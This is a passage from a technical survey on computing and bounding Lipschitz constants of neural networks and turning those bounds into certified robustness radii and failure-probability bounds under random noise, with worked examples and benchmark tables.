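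Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, even for a two-layer network. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh et al., 2022) cites a result by Jordan and Dimakis that the constant of a ReLU network is also "strongly inapproximable". Unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false, any fast method that always returns a valid upper bound must be very loose on some networks, though it may still be tight on the networks that people use.

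### Multiplying the layer norms

The fastest bound to compute treats each layer separately. A weight matrix stretches a vector by at most the matrix's spectral norm, which is its largest singular value, and a ReLU never increases the distance between two values. Multiplying the spectral norms of all the layers therefore gives a global upper bound on L. This method requires only the weights and takes little compute, even for large networks.

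Other activation functions multiply the bound by their own Lipschitz constants. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that earlier papers used a constant of 1 for the sigmoid function, whose true constant is 1/4. Correcting this across ten sigmoid layers lowers the bound by a factor of about a million.

A two-neuron block that computes the absolute value shows why the product of spectral norms is a loose bound. Since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), the first layer can map x to (x, −x) and the second can add the two ReLU outputs. Each layer has a spectral norm of √2, so the product is 2, but the absolute value has L = 1. The product is too large because no input achieves the maximum stretch in both layers. The first layer moves the two neurons' values in opposite directions, while the second stretches by √2 only when both values move in the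 same direction.

The error compounds with depth. Ten such blocks in a row still compute |x|, so L is still 1, but the product is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which makes the certified radius 1,024 times too small. Merging the adding step of each block with the first step of the next doesn't help, because the merged matrix has a spectral norm of 2.

### Using the cancellation between layers

Combettes and Pesquet found a bound that accounts for some of this cancellation. Pintore and Després derive it by writing each D as ½(I + Z), where I is the identity matrix and Z is diagonal with entries between −1 and 1. Expanding the Jacobian then gives 2^ℓ terms. In each term, weight matrices with an I between them multiply directly and can cancel, while a Z keeps its neighbours separate. The bound multiplies the norms of the separate blocks in each term and averages these products over all the terms. It never exceeds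 the product of the layer norms.

For one absolute-value block, the term with I is the product of the row (1, 1) and the column (1, −1), which is 0, and the term with Z is 2. Their average is 1, the exact constant. For ten blocks, 1,023 of the 1,024 terms are 0 because they contain a cancelling pair, and the last term is 1,024, so the average is again 1. But the number of terms doubles with every hidden layer and passes a billion at 30 layers.

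Virmaux and Scaman proposed a different compromise. They split every weight matrix with a singular value decomposition and search the on/off patterns of one layer at a time. With three hidden layers of 20 neurons, this reduces about 10¹⁸ patterns to about three million. The search is still infeasible for a layer with hundreds of neurons, so they approximate the maximum over its patterns. The approximation can fall below the true maximum, so the result is no longer a guaranteed upper bound.

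Pintore and Després work in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, where they can replace every weight by its absolute value and take the norm of the resulting matrix product. This bound takes little computation and is never worse than the product of norms, but it still gives 1,024 on the ten blocks because taking absolute values removes the minus signs that produce the cancellation. Their second bound is at least as tight as Combettes and Pesquet's in these norms, and it was exact on a test network whose true constant they knew.

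### Interval bounds on the Jacobian

A local bound can use the fact that many ReLUs don't switch near a given input. Fast-Lip, which Weng and colleagues published in 2018, bounds every entry of the Jacobian over a ball around the input:

1. Compute a range for the incoming value of each ReLU over the whole ball.
2. Give the ReLU a slope of 1 if the range is positive, 0 if it is negative, and any slope from 0 to 1 if the range contains zero.
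3. Multiply the weight matrices and these slopes together, keeping a lower and an upper limit for each entry.
4. Take the largest norm that a matrix within those limits can have.

This works well on the ten absolute-value blocks, giving a bound of 1 over any ball. In the first block, both ReLU slopes are uncertain, and their difference lies between −1 and 1. The output of that block is never negative, so in every later block the first ReLU is on and the second is off, except when the input is exactly zero. Each of the nine later blocks therefore multiplies the slope by 1.

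The bounds are looser for trained networks because interval arithmetic ignores the relations between quantities. If a value y has a slope between −1 and 1, then y − y has a slope of 0, but subtracting the interval from itself gives −2 to 2. Every uncertain ReLU adds such errors, and a larger ball makes more ReLUs uncertain. The method therefore suits small radii and networks of moderate depth. RecurJac, published in 2019, computes the ranges recursively from layer to layer, which gives tighter limits but takes more computation.

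### Semidefinite programming

LipSDP (Fazlyab et al., 2019) preserves relations that interval methods discard. For two inputs to the network, let u be the difference between the values entering one ReLU and s the difference between its outputs. Since the slope of a ReLU lies between 0 and 1, s lies between 0 and u, so s(u − s) ≥ 0. LipSDP combines one such inequality for each neuron into a proof that the network's output changes by at most L times the change in its input.

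For the absolute-value block, the proof fits on one line. If the inputs differ by Δ, the values entering the two ReLUs differ by Δ and −Δ, and the block's outputs differ by s₁ + s₂. Expanding both sides confirms that

Δ² − (s₁ + s₂)² = 2·s₁(Δ − s₁) + 2·s₂(−Δ − s₂) + (Δ − s₁ + s₂)².

The first two terms on the right are each twice a quantity that is nonnegative by the neurons' inequalities, and the last term is a square, so the right side is at least zero. The output therefore never changes by more than the input, and L = 1. Adding the same identity for ten blocks proves L = 1 for the whole chain.

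In a real network, the right multipliers for the neurons aren't known in advance. LipSDP searches for the multipliers that give the smallest provable L while keeping the leftover quadratic expression nonnegative. That condition is equivalent to a certain matrix being positive semidefinite, so the search is a semidefinite program, a convex problem with standard solvers.

LipSDP computes a global upper bound on the Lipschitz constant from the network's weights and the limits on its activation slopes. Zhou and colleagues describe the bounds from this approach as tight. But its matrix has a row for every neuron, so general solvers become impractical at thousands of neurons. ECLipsE (2024) replaces the single large matrix condition with a sequence of small ones, one per layer. The amount of computation then grows in proportion to depth, but the bound is somewhat looser, and a very wide layer still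 produces a large matrix.

The last column of the table follows from the calculations above.

| Method | Scope | What limits its size | Bound for ten absolute-value blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | Global | Very little | 1,024 |
| Combettes–Pesquet | Global | Number of terms doubles with each layer | 1 |
| Interval Jacobian | Local | Ranges widen with depth and radius | 1 |
| Semidefinite program | Global | One matrix row per neuron | 1 |
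| All on/off patterns | Global | Number of patterns doubles with each neuron | 1 |

The example favours the more careful methods because all of its looseness comes from one simple cancellation. In a trained network, their bounds would usually differ from each other and from the true constant.

### Estimates that can fall below the true constant

Every bound so far is at least as large as L. Sampling gradients is much easier for a large network, but the steepest gradient in a sample is only a *lower* bound on L. If it is smaller than L, the certified radius computed from it will be too large.

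CLEVER (2018), by Weng and colleagues, tries to correct for this with extreme value theory. It samples batches of points around an input and records the largest gradient norm in each batch. It then fits a distribution with a finite upper limit to these maxima and takes that limit as the local Lipschitz constant. Dividing the margin by this constant gives the CLEVER score, an estimate of the smallest perturbation that could change the prediction.

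Goodfellow objected in the same year that an estimate of a bound is not a bound. His example was gradient masking, where a network's gradients don't reflect how its output changes. Suppose a classifier first rounds each pixel to one of 256 levels. Almost every sampled gradient is then zero, so the estimated constant is zero and the estimated radius is unlimited, even if moving a few pixels by one level changes the prediction. Weng and colleagues replied with an extension that replaces the rounding step with a smooth function when computing gradients. This works for a masking step that the tester knows about, but the general objection still applies, because even a network without rounding can have a steep region that no sample reached. Zhou and colleagues report that Jordan and Dimakis found inaccurate CLEVER results even on small networks.

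Sampled gradients do support a weaker claim. If 69,000 independent random points all have gradient norms below some value, the zero-failure rule gives 99.9% confidence that fewer than one random point in 10,000 has a gradient norm above that value.

Even the product of layer norms can be too low in practice. Programs usually compute a spectral norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector lines up with the direction the matrix stretches most. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early gives an underestimate. Brau and colleagues recommend Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above.

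They also describe how Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the reference implementation of Leino and colleagues' globally robust networks. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius. Zhou and colleagues avoid rounding errors by using arbitrary-precision interval arithmetic, but their method doesn't scale to large networks. For now, a Lipschitz certificate for a large network depends on the correctness of ordinary floating-point code as well as the theorem.

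### Networks built to be 1-Lipschitz

Because L is hard to measure, many researchers fix it in advance. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, then so is the network, and one run of the network gives both the prediction and a certified radius of g(x)/√2. The product of layer norms then takes little compute and can be close to the true value of L. Orthogonal matrices preserve all lengths, so in a stack of them no layer stretches a direction that the next one shrinks.

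One way to impose the constraint is to add a penalty to the loss function that pushes each weight matrix towards orthogonality, but the matrices become only approximately orthogonal, so the guarantee is not strict. A more common approach is to compute the weights from unconstrained parameters with a formula whose result is always orthogonal. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for every square matrix θ. A third option is to start with orthogonal weights and design each training step to keep them orthogonal.

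The absolute-value example also illustrates a problem with ReLUs. Scaling the ten blocks down until the product of their norms equals 1 leaves a network that computes |x|/1,024, which is valid but nearly flat. Designers therefore use activation functions that preserve lengths, such as sorting pairs of values or taking the absolute value directly. ReLUs can also work inside a residual layer, which adds its input to its output. For example, the function x + 2·max(0, −x) equals |x| and belongs to a family of layers with a proven constant of 1. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that such residual ReLU networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a bounded region. Nobody has yet proved the same for several outputs, which a classifier with more than two classes needs.

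A 1-Lipschitz network can still have margins close to zero, which makes its certificates correct but useless. Training therefore uses a loss that encourages a margin of at least √2·r, where r is the desired radius. Constraints looser than 1-Lipschitz can also improve robustness. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained two small CIFAR-10 networks with bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. Both reached about 45% accuracy, but the network with the lower bound kept its accuracy under larger attacks.

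### Certified accuracy and its cost

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the highest certified accuracies for this approach on most of the standard benchmarks tested. Its network keeps its weights orthogonal during training and replaces convolutions with simple shifts of the image features, which let it grow to two billion weights. The table uses the paper's figures to compare this network with earlier ones, including BRONet (Lai et al., 2025).

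| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Network | Weights | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | BRONet | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 108/255 | BRONet | 68 million | 87.2% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 108/255 | LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | BRONet | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% |
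| ImageNet, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, 1 | LiResNet | 51 million | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| ImageNet, 1 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% |

These radii are small. A radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, allows one colour value in a CIFAR-10 image to change by 36 of its 255 levels, or all 3,072 values to change by about two-thirds of a level each. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 typically has an L2 norm about 39 times this radius.

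Training for robustness at larger radii lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. The two-billion-weight LipNeXt classifies 57.0% of ImageNet images correctly when trained for the smaller radius and 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers have long exceeded 80%. On CIFAR-10 without extra training data, an older network, AOL, certifies 49.0% of images at 108/255, compared with 45.9% for a 64-million-weight LipNeXt, but AOL's clean accuracy is ten points lower.

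Enlarging the network helps, though less than the main comparison suggests. Hu and colleagues claim that LipNeXt improves certified accuracy on ImageNet by 3 percentage points at 36/255, but they compare it with a BRONet trained without artificially generated images, which reaches 37.6%. With those images BRONet reaches 40.7%, half a point behind a LipNeXt more than 20 times its size. LipNeXt did not use generated images on ImageNet and might gain from them too. On CIFAR-10, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million weights without extra data raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, and adding generated images reversed it. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which doubling the training data added about five points of certified accuracy.

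A theorem by Bubeck and Sellke (2021) suggests that low Lipschitz constants need large networks. It applies to networks that fit noisy training data more closely than the noise in the labels should allow. If the inputs have dimension d, are scaled to a length of about 1 and come from a suitably regular distribution, a network with w weights that fits n examples this closely has a Lipschitz constant at least of order √(nd/w). Although about n weights are enough to fit the data, doing so with a Lipschitz constant of order 1 takes about nd weights, which is about 154 million for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. This figure is a rough guide at best, because the theorem leaves out constant factors and real images are not spread evenly over 3,072 dimensions.

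### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, are harder to bound because of their attention layers. Attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over the sequence, and the weights depend on dot products between the vectors. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that standard dot-product attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant.

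Their one-dimensional case shows why. Suppose three tokens have values 0, m and −m, and the first token's attention weight on each token is proportional to the exponential of the product of the two tokens' values. All three weights are equal because the first token's value is 0. Increasing that value slightly shifts weight from −m to m, and the output rises at a rate of 2m²/3 + 1/3. This rate is 67 for m = 10 and about 6,667 for m = 100, and it grows without limit as m increases.

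The constant is finite if the inputs stay within a fixed range, but its value depends on that range. Kim and colleagues replaced the dot products with squared distances and tied two of the layer's weight matrices together, which makes the constant finite over all inputs. However, their upper bound in the ℓ2 norm grows slightly faster than the square root of the sequence length.

Newhouse and colleagues trained whole transformers with an enforced Lipschitz bound. They limited every weight matrix after each training step, rescaled the attention scores, removed layer normalization, and replaced each residual sum with a weighted average. The weighted average prevents the constant from doubling at every layer, as it can when a 1-Lipschitz layer's output is simply added to its input. They then bounded the size of the activations and multiplied the resulting constants through the network. They measured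 distance by the largest root-mean-square change in any token's vector, so their constants are not comparable with the ℓ2 constants for images.

A small model trained on Shakespeare reached 60% accuracy at predicting the next token with a bound below 2. On internet text, a model with 145 million weights and a bound of 10 predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. Loosening the limit on the weights raised accuracy to 36.5% but also raised the bound to 10¹¹⁰. Matching the baseline took four times as much training text and a bound of 10²⁶⁴. That bound is vacuous as a robustness certificate because any radius derived from it would be far too small to register in ordinary computer arithmetic.

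The true constant of that model may be much lower. The model's largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, which suggests that it operates far from the worst case the bound allows. Newhouse and colleagues composed their bound from separate constants for each component, so it can miss cancellations, just as the product of layer norms can. They left tighter methods to future work.

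Text also needs a different distance measure, because an attacker changes words or characters rather than making small numerical changes. Brau and colleagues describe a method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that bounds each layer's constant relative to an edit distance and certifies robustness up to some number of edits in a single run. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks.

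## From a Lipschitz bound to a failure probability

The certified radius in the running example is far too small to cover random noise. With a margin of 1.0 and L = 1, the radius is 1.0, while the noise typically has length 5.5. The chance that a draw falls inside the radius is below 10⁻¹⁶⁰⁰. The same Lipschitz constant still gives a strong bound on the failure probability p, because random noise hardly ever moves the input far in the direction that lowers the margin fastest.

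In this section, L is a Lipschitz bound for the margin itself. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) derives such a bound for each pair of classes by multiplying the norms of the earlier layers by the norm of the difference between the two classes' rows in the last weight matrix. The largest of these bounds is a valid L.

### Gaussian concentration

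Let m be the mean margin, the average of g(x + z) over the noise z. If the noise is independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, then for every t > 0

P( g(x + z) ≤ m − t ) ≤ exp( −t² / (2L²σ²) ).

*On the Noise Robustness of Simultaneous Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2016), a paper on signal recovery, states this standard probability result for σ = 1. When the mean margin is positive, setting t = m gives p ≤ exp(−m²/(2L²σ²)), in which the input dimension d doesn't appear.

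We can see why from a linear classifier, whose margin changes by w·z, where w is a fixed vector of length L. This change is a sum of independent Gaussian terms, so it is Gaussian with standard deviation exactly Lσ. Noise in the 3,071 directions orthogonal to w lengthens the perturbation but does not affect the margin. The failure probability is therefore Φ(−m/(Lσ)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

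For a curved margin, we can add the noise in many tiny independent steps and, after each one, compute the expected final margin given the noise so far. This expectation is an average of functions with Lipschitz constant L, so its own constant is at most L. A tiny step changes it by at most L times the step's component along the gradient, and that component's variance doesn't depend on d. The variances of these changes add up to at most L²σ², so the average of exp(λ(m − g(x + z))) is at most exp(λ²L²σ²/2) for every λ > 0, just as for a Gaussian variable with standard deviation Lσ. Markov's inequality then bounds the tail by exp(λ²L²σ²/2 − λt), and choosing λ = t/(L²σ²) gives the formula above.

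The table gives the results for a mean margin of 1.0 and σ = 0.1.

| L | Worst-case radius if g(x) = 1.0 | Upper bound on p | Exact p for a linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.004 | 0.0004 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.16 |

By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a linear margin falls a given distance below its median at least as often as any other margin with the same L. A tester who has a lower bound on the median margin can therefore use the smaller figures in the last column.

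The bound is very sensitive to L, which is squared inside an exponential. It depends on m and L only through their ratio R = m/L, and equals exp(−R²/(2σ²)). For the bound to guarantee a failure probability of at most one in a million, R must be at least 5.3σ. Typical noise on a CIFAR-10 image has length 55σ, so at R = 5.3σ the bound covers noise about ten times longer than R. For a photograph with 150,000 coordinates, typical noise is more than 70 times longer.

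Networks built to have a small Lipschitz constant can already get useful bounds. The largest LipNeXt in the previous section certified 55.8% of CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 0.42. If the mean margins under noise were as large as the clean margins, those images would have failure probabilities below one in a million for σ up to 0.08. The bound is much weaker for ordinary networks. The margin of the ResNet-56 that Brau and colleagues plotted fell to zero within a distance of 0.07, so even with the best possible L and no loss of mean margin, the bound on its failure probability at σ = 0.1 would be 0.78.

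### The mean margin can differ from the clean margin

The formula uses the mean margin m, but one run on the clean input gives g(x). The difference is easy to miss, and the Lipschitz constant does little to limit it. The margin changes by at most L times the length of the noise, so m and g(x) can differ by up to about Lσ√d. In the running example with L = 1, this is 5.5, more than five times the margin.

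A margin of 1 − ‖z‖ has a Lipschitz constant of L = 1 and a clean margin of 1.0, yet its failure probability under the noise is almost 1. Its mean under the noise is about −4.5, and practically every draw changes the prediction.

For a linear margin the two quantities are equal, so the difference comes from curvature. When the margin is smooth, the difference is roughly σ²/2 times the sum of its second derivatives over all d coordinates, so small negative second derivatives can add up. With σ = 0.1 and 3,072 coordinates, an average second derivative of about −0.065 is enough to reduce a margin of 1.0 to about zero.

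Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, also find this shift in language models and call it perturbation-induced bias. They made changes to prompts that a human reader would consider harmless, such as adding typing errors or invisible characters, or changing the formatting. For a large proportion of the features they examined, the average value under perturbation differed from the value on the clean prompt. They conclude that a small Lipschitz constant does not by itself make a model robust, because lowering it does not remove the shift.

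Their remedy is to subtract a constant from the affected output, which moves the decision threshold. This correction helps when the perturbation shifts most inputs in the same direction. In their experiments with three models of seven to eight billion weights, the correction sometimes didn't help, and the perturbation sometimes made the model more robust.

### Combining the constant with samples

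The mean margin is much easier to estimate than the probability of a rare failure. The average of n sampled margins is a function of all n × d noise coordinates, with Lipschitz constant L/√n. By the same inequality, the average exceeds the true mean by more than s with probability at most exp(−ns²/(2L²σ²)). For L = 1 and σ = 0.1, the average of 100 samples overestimates the mean by more than 0.05 with probability at most 4 × 10⁻⁶.

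Suppose the 100 runs have an average margin of 1.0. The tester can state, with confidence 1 − 4 × 10⁻⁶, that the mean margin is at least 0.95 and that p is at most 3 × 10⁻²⁰. The zero-failure rule would need about 5 × 10²⁰ runs without a failure to reach this bound at the same confidence, which would take 16 million years at a million runs per second.

The advantage disappears quickly as L grows. The next table assumes an observed average of 1.0 and uses the same confidence throughout.

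| Method | Bound on p after 100 runs | Bound on p after 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound, L = 1 | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 3 × 10⁻²² |
| Lipschitz bound, L = 2 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Lipschitz bound, L = 3 | 0.018 | 0.0046 |
| Lipschitz bound, L = 10 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Zero-failure rule, no failures seen | 0.12 | 0.0012 |

With L = 3, the Lipschitz bound is smaller than the zero-failure bound after 100 runs but larger after 10,000. More runs estimate the mean margin more precisely, but they can't bring the Lipschitz bound below 0.004, its value when the mean is known. The zero-failure bound keeps falling as long as no run fails. A tester can compute both bounds from the same runs and report the smaller one, provided that the total δ is split between them.

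For L = 1, the bound on p is far smaller than δ, so quoting it as the overall chance of being wrong would be misleading. Improving the confidence takes few extra runs, since going from 100 to 400 lowers δ to 2 × 10⁻²².

The Lipschitz constant must also hold over the region the noise reaches. A local constant for the ball of radius 1.0 is not enough when the noise has length 5.5. A constant for the ball of radius 6.5 would be enough, because the chance of a longer draw is below 10⁻³⁷ and the tester can add that to the bound on the failure probability. But the interval methods of the previous section become very loose over so large a ball, so in practice the tester will usually need a global constant, from a network designed to have a small L.

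*The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (2023) combines L with samples in a related way. The Gaussian Poincaré inequality limits the variance of an output under the noise to L²σ². When the variance is small, Bernstein's inequality gives a tighter bound from the same number of samples. According to the paper, forcing L too low can reduce the classifier's performance.

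### Concentration without a proven constant

Some methods use the same exponential averages but estimate the spread of the output instead of proving a limit on it. Deriving a tail bound from such an average is called the Cramér–Chernoff method, and Zhao lists two estimators of probabilistic robustness built on it.

*Probabilistic Robustness Estimates for Feed-forward Neural Networks* tracks how noise propagates through the network and bounds the probability that the output moves more than a given distance from its value on the clean input. It estimates the network's local variation at the training points and turns the resulting condition into a training penalty. The paper reports that its estimates matched the observed robustness very well on several public datasets, but they are not sound bounds because the network may be steeper between the training points than at them.

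*CC-Cert* (2021) uses only samples, so it can handle rotations and translations as well as added noise. The tester draws random transformations, measures how much the output changes, and estimates the exponential average from the sample. Rare, very large values can dominate an exponential average, and a sample may contain none of them, so the bound holds only under an extra assumption about how much the sampled quantity varies. A proven L makes this assumption unnecessary but restricts the noise to distributions for which concentration holds.

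### Which noise the bound covers

Other noise distributions inherit the bound if they can be written as a Lipschitz function of independent Gaussian variables. The constants then multiply.

For correlated Gaussian noise, σ becomes the noise's largest standard deviation in any direction, which is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix Σ. *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models* (2025) uses this form for networks that turn Gaussian noise into data. Suppose that a random brightness shift moves all 3,072 values by the same Gaussian amount with standard deviation 0.1. Each value has the same noise as before, but the noise now lies along one direction, where its standard deviation is 5.5. For L = 1, the bound on p rises from 2 × 10⁻²² to 0.98.

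This is pessimistic if the margin barely depends on brightness. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of Classifiers to Uniform ℓp and Gaussian Noise*, showed that for a linear classifier only the noise along its weight vector w matters, so the relevant standard deviation is ‖√Σ w‖/‖w‖. If only L is known, the bound has to allow for the steepest direction also being the noisiest.

Clipping each pixel to the range from 0 to 1 never increases the distance between two images, so the clipped margin has the same Lipschitz constant, and the tester only has to clip the samples used for the mean. Rounding to 256 levels is not continuous, but it moves a CIFAR-10 image by at most 0.11. Subtracting 0.11·L from the margin accounts for this and raises the bound on the failure probability for L = 1 to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸.

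The Gaussian bound also covers independent uniform noise between −a and a in each coordinate. Applying Φ to a standard Gaussian variable and rescaling gives this distribution, and this mapping has slope at most a√(2/π), or about 0.8a. The bound therefore treats uniform noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.138, which gives 4 × 10⁻¹² for L = 1. Noise of a fixed length r in a random direction behaves much like Gaussian noise with σ = r/√d. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) gives one concentration bound for both, up to an unspecified constant, and uses it to study how well networks with a small L can fit noisy labels.

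Arbitrary bounded noise is different. If all that a tester knows is that the coordinates are independent and lie between −c and c, the usual tool is McDiarmid's inequality, which limits the effect of changing one coordinate at a time and adds up the limits. The tail bound becomes exp(−t²/(2dc²L²)), with d in the denominator. For c = 0.1, L = 1 and t = 1.0 it equals 0.98. The language-model certificate of Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues has this form. For m inputs of dimension n and a total failure probability of φ, an output with constant γ stays within

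C + cγ√(2n ln(2m/φ))

of its clean value, where C bounds the shift in the mean. (Their m counts inputs and is not the mean margin.) The square root of the dimension multiplies the constant, so certificates of this kind are much weaker than Gaussian ones.

The loss isn't just an artefact of the proof. Suppose each of the 3,072 coordinates independently moves by +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. The distance from the noise vector to the nearest outcome with at least as many minus signs as plus signs is a function with L = 1, and it is zero about half the time. But because a coordinate can only change sign by a jump of 0.2, the distance reaches 1.0 or more in nearly a fifth of draws. Under Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation, a function with L = 1 exceeds its median by 1.0 with probability at most 8 × 10⁻²⁴. A theorem by Talagrand gives a dimension-free bound for convex functions,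 but the margin of a neural network is not generally convex.

### Covering the region with balls

With a Lipschitz bound L, each run at a point with margin g also certifies a ball of radius g/L around that point. If these balls cover the whole region of interest, they give a worst-case guarantee for that region without any assumptions about the noise.

The number of balls needed makes this infeasible for images. Halving the radius of a ball in d dimensions divides its volume by 2ᵈ, so covering a ball with others of half its radius takes at least 2ᵈ of them. This minimum is 32 for the five inputs of the ACAS Xu networks and about 10⁹²⁵ for 3,072 inputs.

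Covering most of the noise instead of all of it would still take too many balls. Among balls of radius 1.0, the one centred on the original image contains the largest share of the Gaussian noise, and that share is below 10⁻¹⁶⁰⁰. Covering even 1% of the noise would therefore take more than 10¹⁵⁹⁸ balls. Concentration avoids this problem because it bounds the total probability of the unsafe points without identifying where they are.

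The ε-nets of Blohm and colleagues avoid it too, because their sample doesn't have to come close to every input.

### The gap between random and adversarial noise

The factor of √d between typical noise and the certified radius also appears in measurements of real networks. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) distinguished robustness to random noise from adversarial robustness, mainly for linear and quadratic classifiers. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the analysis to nonlinear ones.

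If the decision boundary is flat and lies at distance a from an input, a random perturbation must have length about a√d to change the prediction, where d is the input dimension. Only the component perpendicular to the boundary matters, and in a random direction that component is about 1/√d of the total length. For a photograph, √d is close to 400, which explains how a network can withstand clearly visible noise and fail under an invisible adversarial perturbation.

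Fawzi and colleagues also considered partly random noise, where an attacker can choose any perturbation within a random subspace of dimension m. The distance is then about a√(d/m). If m is 1% of d, the attacker needs a perturbation only ten times the minimum length, whatever d is. A guarantee for random noise therefore loses most of its value if an adversary can influence even a small part of the noise.

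The theorem requires a nearly flat boundary, with a radius of curvature at least 5d/m times the distance a. For a single random direction in a CIFAR-10 image, this factor is more than 15,000. The margin 1 − ‖z‖ violates this condition. Its boundary is a sphere around the input, so random and adversarial noise reach it at the same distance.

In experiments on four networks, the formula a√(d/m) was accurate to within about 10% on average for subspaces with between 1% and 100% of the dimensions. Fawzi and colleagues could not measure the boundary's curvature in high dimensions, so they inspected two-dimensional sections, which looked flat except where the regions of several classes meet. Their averages exclude the fully random case, m = 1, but Franceschi and colleagues tested random noise directly. They searched for the noise level at which 1.5% of draws changed the prediction and compared it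 with a formula containing one fitted constant. The constant fitted on a linear digit classifier also worked for VGG-19, a deep ImageNet network. The same formula correctly predicted that most images keep their label when stored with only three bits per colour value.

Both groups had to use an attack to estimate *a* for deep networks, and an attack may miss a closer adversarial example. Their results are good evidence that large networks have flat boundaries near typical images, and therefore that the mean margin often stays close to the clean margin. They don't prove this for any particular image, so a certificate still needs sampled margins.

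Kůrková (2026), in *Robustness of Deep ReLU Networks to Misclassification of High-Dimensional Data*, proved a bound that needs neither L nor the mean margin. The ReLUs of a network divide the input space into convex cells, and within each cell the prediction is constant once the decision boundary counts as a cell wall too. A cell has at most as many faces as the network has units, N. For noise of fixed length r in a random direction,

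p ≤ N · exp( −a²d / (2r²) ),

where a is now the distance to the nearest cell face. Each face acts as a linear classifier that the noise might cross, and the factor N adds up their probabilities.

The bound is hard to use because a is likely to be small. It treats every crossing as a failure, even when a single ReLU switches and the prediction doesn't change. For a network with 100,000 units and noise equivalent to σ = 0.1, the bound is vacuous unless the nearest face is at least 0.48 away. In a network this large, some ReLU is likely to be close to switching at almost any input.

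Kůrková concludes that deep ReLU networks suit high-dimensional data because the bound improves exponentially with d. This improvement holds if the total length r stays fixed as the dimension grows. Sensor noise usually has a fixed size per pixel, so r grows like σ√d, and d cancels out of the exponent. At a fixed distance from the nearest face, increasing a camera's resolution without changing the noise per pixel would therefore not improve the bound.

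## Probability bounds from linear relaxation and branch and bound

A global Lipschitz constant has to allow for the steepest slope in any direction, anywhere in the input space. Many worst-case verifiers instead compute two linear functions that bound the margin from above and below throughout a ball around one input. The distribution of a linear function of random noise is easy to calculate or bound, so these functions also give bounds on the failure probability p without running the network on noise samples. The linear bounds are tight only for small balls, so for larger ones a verifier can split the problem into parts and bound each part separately.

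### Enclosing the margin

As with interval bounds on the Jacobian, the verifier first finds a range from l to u for the value v entering each ReLU over the whole ball. If the range contains zero, the verifier encloses the ReLU between two lines. The upper line, u(v − l)/(u − l), joins the ends of the graph, and the lower line can be αv for any α between 0 and 1.

The verifier then works backwards from the margin to the input. Where the margin depends on a ReLU's output with a positive coefficient, it substitutes the lower line, and where the coefficient is negative, the upper line. Each substitution can only lower the result. After the last one,

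g(x + z) ≥ μ + A·z

for every perturbation z in the ball, where A holds one coefficient per input coordinate and μ is the value of the linear bound at the clean input. The opposite choices give a linear upper bound.

Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, work through a small example with two inputs and four ReLUs. The network's true output ranges from −33.0 to 18.9 over the chosen region. Interval arithmetic gives bounds of −56 and 32, and linear relaxation gives bounds of −42 and 24.3.

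### From a linear bound to a probability

*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses this linear lower bound to bound the failure probability from above. Whenever μ + A·z is positive, the margin is too, so the probability that the margin is not positive is at most the probability that μ + A·z is not positive.

In the worst case over an ℓ∞ ball of radius r, every coordinate moves by r in the harmful direction, which lowers the linear function by r‖A‖₁, where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coefficients. The prediction is therefore safe if

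r < μ / ‖A‖₁.

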